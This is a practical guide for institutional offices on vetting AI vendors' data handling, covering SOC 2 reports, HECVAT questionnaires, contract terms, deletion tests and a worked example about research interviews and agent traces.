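Sorting uses by risk also saves work. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *AI Vendor Due Diligence Checklist* (2024) lets a buyer apply standard terms to minimal-risk uses and keep the harder questions for the rest. If 30 of an office's 40 AI tools handle only public material, the office can spend its time on the other ten.

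Even sensitive work often needs less material than people send. A researcher looking for themes in an interview can replace names, employers and places with codes and keep the list of codes offline. A programmer who wants to know why an agent failed can send the 20 steps before the failure instead of all 400.

An office can also limit which folders an AI assistant may search, so that the assistant can't add documents such as the minutes of a misconduct inquiry to a prompt.

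### Drawing the chain of companies

The office should then ask the vendor, in writing, which companies' computers can read a request, what each company keeps, and for how long. Public institutions already ask for some of this information. The Teacher Retirement System of Texas's *Artificial Intelligence Assessment Form* has vendors describe any subprocessors and any third- or fourth-party technology in their AI. Wichita State University's *Data Management Questions for User* covers transfers to third parties, backups, and how the vendor will return and destroy data when the contract ends.

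For the committee-papers assistant, the chain might include the vendor, its cloud host, a monitoring company, a vector database, a gateway and a model provider. If each of the six had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the data in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent. With three companies it would be about 6 per cent. The real risks are unequal and partly shared, but an institution can still reduce them by finding out which optional features bring in extra companies and turning off the features nobody uses.

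Vendors often answer in generalities. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) warns them that a phrase such as "the vendor handles testing" needs a specific role, control or piece of evidence behind it. By that standard, a vendor should replace "we keep data only as long as necessary" with a statement such as "our error logs contain full prompts and expire after 14 days." If a vendor admits that it doesn't know what its model provider keeps, the institution has a reason to wait, since Notion learned what Fireworks had kept only after thieves had taken it.

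The best time to question a vendor is before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale. Under Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, state agencies assess a vendor during procurement and use the findings to decide what the contract should require.

### Reading the report as a buyer

A buyer can learn much of a SOC 2 report's scope from its title page. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has put its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) online. The full title names one platform, Production Inspect Action, and limits the opinion to the design of security controls on 1 August 2025. A buyer therefore can't rely on the report for METR's other systems or for evidence that the controls worked over time.

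For the rest of the report, Deloitte (2025) advises customers to write down their answers to a set of questions, including whether the boundaries of the system are clear. A small office can use this list:

| What to check | What the office wants to find | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | A current licence and enrolment in peer review | Don't rely on the report |
| Period | A Type 2 report on 6 to 12 months that ended recently | Ask what has changed since, and when the next report is due |
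| Categories | Confidentiality as well as security | Ask how the vendor checks its own deletion |
| System description | The product, its logs, uploaded files and backups | Treat anything missing as unaudited |
| Carve-outs | Every important company in the chain | Ask for the missing company's own report |
| Exceptions | None that affect who can read prompts or when the vendor deletes them | Ask for evidence of the fix |
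| Customer's duties | Duties the office can carry out | Assign each one to a named person, or choose another tool |

State boards generally let anyone look up a firm's licence online. AICPA's *Peer Review for the public* (2023) describes a public file of accounting firms and a separate list of firms that the peer review programme has terminated. The file gives every enrolled firm's status and last review date, but AICPA's *PR Oversight and Transparency* (2025) explains that the result appears only if the firm belongs to certain AICPA groups or has agreed to publish it. Secureframe, a compliance automation company, counted 24,041 firms in the file and found public ratings for 9,083, of which 84.6 per cent were clean passes. A buyer has to ask the firms without a public rating, more than six in ten, for their peer review reports.

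A new audit firm may not have a peer review report. Its first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Secureframe, and it can issue SOC 2 reports in the meantime. The buyer should also check the type of review. A firm that does SOC 2 work needs a system review, which covers how it manages quality across its practice. An engagement review is for firms that do only simpler work (AICPA, 2026).

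The office can check the scope by searching the PDF for the product's name, then for "log", "batch", "backup" and "delete". The length of the system description is also a clue. In the 2024 benchmark study that Mondaq summarises, descriptions averaged 24.4 pages and only 6.7 per cent had fewer than ten, so a five-page description of a complicated AI service would be unusual.

Buyers will often find exceptions about staff access. In EY's survey of more than 2,000 SOC reports, 40 per cent of the exceptions in SOC 2 reports concerned access to systems. These exceptions are more serious if the systems held prompts or if unauthorised people had access for a long time. For example, letting a former engineer read request logs for a month is much more serious than finishing an access review a week late.

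Sometimes an auditor can't test a control because nothing triggered it. If the vendor had no security incidents, for example, the auditor couldn't examine how it handled one. According to Mondaq, auditors will probably point this out less often under recent AICPA guidance, and readers should ask follow-up questions. The buyer could ask when the vendor last rehearsed its incident plan and what went wrong.

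### Signs of a templated report

A template is easiest to spot by comparing reports. A university may already hold reports on several vendors from the same audit firm, and it can usually compare them internally without breaking its confidentiality agreements. It can also compare a vendor's report with the previous year's. These are the main warning signs:

- The sample sizes, risk assessments and test procedures are identical for different companies. The AICPA considers an audit of this kind a departure from professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy.
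- The controls don't suit the business. Sean Linton of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group suggested this check in the Journal of Accountancy. An inference provider's report that never mentions models or customers' API keys would fail it.
- Most tests consist of asking the vendor's staff. "Asked the manager whether the company deletes old files" is a much weaker test than "compared 25 deletion requests with the storage records".
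- Nothing happened all year. shiwani42, in *The Company Selling Compliance Was Not Compliant Itself*, relays DeepDelver's allegation that all 259 Type 2 reports in the Delve leak showed no incidents, no staff changes and no departing customers.
- The company that sold the compliance software answers questions meant for the auditor. Shnider thinks buyers should take note of this.

An empty list of leavers is more suspicious at a large vendor than at a small one. If each employee has a 4 per cent chance of leaving in a given quarter, a company of 50 has about a 13 per cent chance of losing nobody, so an empty list is believable. For a company of 300, the chance that nobody leaves is about one in 200,000.

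A lack of exceptions is weaker evidence. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) asserts that a "perfect" report doesn't really exist, but about 60 per cent of the reports that HITRUST examined had no exceptions. *The Delve Scandal* (Lazzarotti, 2026), from the law firm Jackson Lewis, argues more cautiously that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny, which is a point about the pattern rather than any one vendor.

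None of these signs proves that an auditor skipped the work, but a buyer who notices two or three should ask the vendor to arrange a short call with the auditor. On the call, the buyer should ask how the auditor tested one important control, such as the deletion of uploaded files. An auditor who did the test should be able to describe it easily.

### HECVAT and its AI questions

Universities can use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) to ask a vendor many of their questions. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, developed it with two partner organisations, and colleges can use and modify it for free, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. The vendor fills in a workbook about its security, privacy and accessibility. Version 4, released in February 2025, added questions about the vendor's use of AI.

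The workbook has 321 questions, of which 69 concern privacy and 32 concern AI, according to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*. The AI questions appear only if the vendor uses AI or plans to within 12 months. In its guide to version 4, SaltyCloud describes several that bear directly on stored prompts:

- whether the vendor uses customers' queries and uploads to fine-tune a model or otherwise influence how it behaves
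- whether the vendor can trace and remove sensitive data from training sets, vector databases and a model's memory
- how much detail the vendor logs about AI activity
- which risks come from other companies' AI
- whether the customer can have the AI features switched off quickly.

A vendor that answers "no" has to explain what it does instead. These questions cover practices that a security-only SOC 2 audit can miss. Logging can be both a protection and a risk, so if a vendor says it keeps detailed logs, the buyer should also ask whether they contain full prompts and when they expire.

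Few small offices can read 321 answers carefully. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* offers a "lite" review, in which the office reads only the critical questions, marked with an asterisk, and gets a separate score for them. According to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025), an institution can also mark any question as non-negotiable, which collects those answers in one place. For an AI tool, the questions on training and data removal are good candidates.

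HECVAT has no pass mark. SaltyCloud lists four usual outcomes, from "approved" to "not approved". It estimates that a light assessment takes two to three weeks and a standard one takes four to eight. These estimates include the vendor's response time.

A vendor has to complete the workbook only once a year and can send the same copy to every customer. EDUCAUSE used to keep a shared index of completed workbooks, but closed it in July 2025 because many had become outdated. A buyer should therefore check when a workbook was completed and ask whether the vendor has added any AI features since.

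The University of Massachusetts requires a HECVAT from every supplier of AI or machine-learning products. A small college may find this harder to enforce. On an EDUCAUSE mailing list (EDUCAUSE, 2021), Nell Feldman called a vendor's refusal to complete one a red flag. In her experience, the vendors that refused were usually new to the market or to higher education and had immature security programmes. A large model provider might instead refuse because it already publishes its terms and doesn't need the sale.

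HECVAT's main weakness is that the vendor assesses itself, and an AI tool may write the answers, as one did for DeepDelver's company. Universities are also considering using AI to review the answers. EDUCAUSE's August 2026 webinar, *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT*, was for offices that lack the time and expertise to review responses. If AI both writes and approves the answers, nobody may have checked whether they are true. An office can reduce this risk by choosing three or four important answers and asking for evidence, such as a screenshot of the deletion setting or the relevant test in the SOC 2 report.

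### Contract terms

A vendor's questionnaire answers may not be binding, so the office should put the important ones in the contract. Nobody seems to publish figures on which terms small buyers get, so the last column of this table is a rough guide.

| Subject | What to ask for | What a small buyer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A period for each service and each store, including logs, uploaded files, embeddings and backups | A list of the vendor's standard periods. Shorter ones if the product has a setting |
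| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Every feature, store and subprocessor that it leaves out | Usually available, since large vendors publish exceptions |
| Training | None on prompts, replies, files or anything derived from them | Usually available on business plans, though "derived" may need discussion |
| Staff access | Who may read content, why, and a record of each occasion | A general limit, but rarely the record |
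| Subprocessors | A current list, and notice before the vendor adds one | Usually both, but not a veto |
| Breaches | Notice within 72 hours, including breaches at subprocessors | Prompt notice, sometimes with a fixed deadline |
| Court orders | Notice before the vendor hands anything over, unless the law forbids it | Often available |
| Deletion | Deletion from every store, with proof | A signed confirmation, but rarely technical records |
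| Audit rights | A new SOC 2 report each year and answers to questions about it | The report, but almost never an inspection |
| Changes of terms | No new use of existing data without written consent | Sometimes. Otherwise, notice and a right to leave |

A retention period for each data store is the most useful of these terms, because "we delete customer data after 30 days" could cover only chat history. A better clause would require the vendor to delete all customer content within 30 days of receiving it, including copies in logs, backups, search indexes and subprocessors' systems, except in the stores listed in a schedule. The schedule may be long, but the buyer will then know which stores are exempt.

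Customers in the European Union and Britain get basic versions of several terms without negotiating. When a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, data protection law there requires a written contract that covers confidentiality, subprocessors, deletion and audits. Many vendors have a standard contract and will sign it with American customers too. The contract may cover only personal data, so the office should ask for the same protection for all content.

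A small buyer can reuse contract language that others have written. Universities often attach a standard data agreement to contracts, and Feldman's office generally asked for data protection language even after a HECVAT assessment. The federal government's new AI clause is another source of wording, particularly the provision that it overrides conflicting terms of service. Universities can also buy through a consortium, which has more to offer a vendor than one small college.

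If the vendor won't change its standard terms, the office can still ask for a short-term contract and the right to leave without penalty when the terms or subprocessors change. It can also choose a different feature. A setting that stops the vendor from storing files is better than a clause promising to delete them, because the office can usually see whether the setting is on.

### After the tool is in use

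Contracts don't stop staff from pasting passwords into prompts, so the institution needs software that scans for credentials before text goes to the vendor. If 2,000 agent traces contain 200 credentials and the scanner catches 99 per cent, two still reach the vendor. Programmers can make those two of little use to anyone who steals them by giving agents credentials that expire after a few hours and open only the systems needed for the task.

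Removing names may not be enough, because people can be identifiable without them. "The only female judge in the county" identifies someone as well as her name does. A researcher who knows the subject should read at least a sample of the edited transcripts.

The office should be equally strict with keys it gives to vendors. David recommends limiting both what each key can access and the network from which it works. A vendor's warning can come too late. In his timeline of the Uber theft, attackers used the stolen credentials on 7 October, two days before Fireworks told Uber. A key that worked only from Fireworks' own network would have been useless on a thief's computer, but an intruder already inside that network could still have used it. Fireworks customers had also stored keys as secrets for evaluation jobs, and the attackers read some of those. A customer should therefore remove a key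 from a vendor's system when the job that needs it ends.

Uploaded files need the same attention. Whoever starts a batch job should download the results, check them, and delete both files the same day. The office can test whether deletion works:

1. Upload a harmless file that contains an unusual phrase and a canary token that alerts the office if anyone uses it.
2. Run the job, delete the file and the results, and note the time.
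3. The next day, try to open the file by its old address, and ask the assistant about the phrase in case it is still in the search index.
4. When the retention period ends, ask the vendor to confirm in writing that no copy remains.
5. Keep the token active for a year.

If the phrase turns up at step 3, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the vendor may still have copies that customers can't see. An alert soon after the upload may come from the vendor's own security software, but one that arrives months later suggests that somebody kept the file.

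The office should also practise cutting off a vendor. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after the first warning, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). It also switched off its Insights feature and told affected customers to change any passwords they had pasted into chats. Few small offices could do this overnight without preparation, because the only person who knows where the access keys are may be away.

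Cutting off a vendor can break other things. Cursor deactivated the key it had issued to Fireworks, replaced stolen credentials in order of risk, and asked the services that had issued its customers' keys to revoke them. As a precaution, it shut down more of its own systems than the evidence required, which temporarily disrupted some features. An institution can rehearse much more simply by disabling the vendor's key for an hour in a quiet week and recording what stops working, who can disable the key, and how long it took.

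An office should keep its own copy of anything it would need. 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks temporarily closed self-service uploads and downloads for batch jobs and training datasets after the breaches. A customer whose only copy was at Fireworks would have had to ask the company for it.

### Running a model on one's own machines

An institution can avoid most of these risks by downloading a model and running it itself. No vendor can then change its terms, train on the prompts or be ordered by a court to produce them, although a court could still order the institution to produce its own logs.

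A small group would find it hard to justify buying a powerful server. In an invented example, the server costs $40,000 and lasts four years, electricity and space cost $3,000 a year, and a tenth of an administrator's time costs $12,000 a year, for a total of $25,000 a year. If a hosted model costs $3 per million tokens, the group would have to process more than 8 billion tokens a year to save money. Coding 300 interviews of 15,000 tokens each, with ten passes per interview, would take 45 million tokens and cost $135 with the hosted model.

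Many tasks don't need a powerful server. Smaller models run on a good desktop computer that the group may already own. They make more mistakes than the best hosted models, so the group should first try one on 20 interviews that people have coded by hand. If the model agrees with the researchers about as often as they agree with one another, a better model would add little.

An institution that runs a model itself is also responsible for securing it. Its staff could leave a server open to the internet, like those Legit Security found, or install tampered software, as some LiteLLM users did. RAND, the US research organisation, lists controls for AI systems that include encrypting keys and automatically detecting unusual traffic. Unlike a sociology department, a large vendor probably has staff who respond to alerts about such traffic overnight.

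The safest arrangement for a small group is a computer with an encrypted disk and no network connection. The researchers copy the model and the transcripts onto it, do the work, and delete the files, including any logs the model's software created. This is slow and awkward, so it suits a few very sensitive files better than daily work. For larger jobs, an institution could use confidential computing on a rented machine as a compromise, if it has staff who can set it up.

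### A decision about interviews and agent traces

A hypothetical research group studies how benefits offices use AI agents. It has 60 interviews with staff and 4,000 traces from agents that handled claims. It wants to analyse both with a hosted tool from a vendor, Larkfield, which offers a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and zero data retention (ZDR). The university's research office has two days to review the request.

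The office first looks at the data. In 12 of the interviews, staff describe wrongdoing by their managers and would be easy to identify even without their names. The other 48 are about workloads and software. The traces consist of 3,700 from a test system with invented claimants and 300 from a real benefits office, which contain staff emails. A scan finds 37 credentials in the test traces, nine of which still work.

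Larkfield's reply shows that requests pass through a cloud host and a gateway to a model provider. ZDR applies only to the model provider. Larkfield itself keeps uploaded transcripts until the user deletes them, and its error logs hold the full text of failed requests for 14 days. The traces would go through a new feature, Trace Analyzer, which uses the provider's batch service. ZDR doesn't cover that service, and the provider keeps the files for 30 days.

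The SOC 2 report comes from a licensed firm that passed peer review in 2024. It covers the year to 30 June 2026, against the security and confidentiality criteria. The auditor tested deletion of uploaded transcripts and found no exceptions. The only exception in the report is an access review that was done late. The report excludes the model provider's controls. It also doesn't cover Trace Analyzer, which Larkfield launched in August.

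Under the consent form, the group may share interviews with "service providers approved by the university" but must handle any account of wrongdoing only on university equipment. The ethics board has approved analysis on a university server, so any hosted tool would need an amendment.

| Material | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 48 ordinary interviews | Use Larkfield | Ethics amendment, codes instead of names, eight interviews at a time, deletion the same day |
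| 12 interviews about wrongdoing | Use an offline university computer | Two researchers have access |
| 3,700 test traces | Use Trace Analyzer | The group first revokes every credential issued for the experiment |
| 300 traces from the real office | Use the offline computer | The benefits office agrees |

Larkfield's report is useful evidence for the ordinary interviews because an auditor tested the control that the group will rely on. The group will work in sets of eight, so somebody who copies the file store gets at most eight interviews. Some text will also remain in the error logs. If each interview takes ten requests and 2 per cent of requests fail, about ten excerpts will stay there for up to 14 days. The office accepts this because the excerpts contain no names and would do little harm if exposed.

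The decision on the test traces seems defensible, even though no auditor has examined Trace Analyzer and the provider will store the files for a month. The claimants are invented, and a thief would gain almost nothing once the group has revoked the credentials. The group has to revoke all of them, not just the 37 that the scanner found.

One of the researchers objects that a university computer may be less secure than Larkfield, which has full-time security staff. She would be right about an ordinary networked server, but the offline computer avoids most of that risk. The extra work is manageable with only 12 interviews and 300 traces.

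Larkfield agrees to put the 14-day limit and the list of ZDR exceptions in the contract, and to notify the university of court orders when the law allows. It refuses to allow an inspection or to give the university a veto over new subprocessors, but the university can leave without penalty if it objects to one. The office accepts those terms for a one-year contract.

If the ethics board refuses the amendment, all 60 interviews will go to the offline computer. If Larkfield's next report covers Trace Analyzer and its deletion of files, the office could reconsider the 300 traces from the real benefits office. It would still keep the 12 interviews about wrongdoing off Larkfield's systems, because a better audit wouldn't change what the group promised those interviewees.
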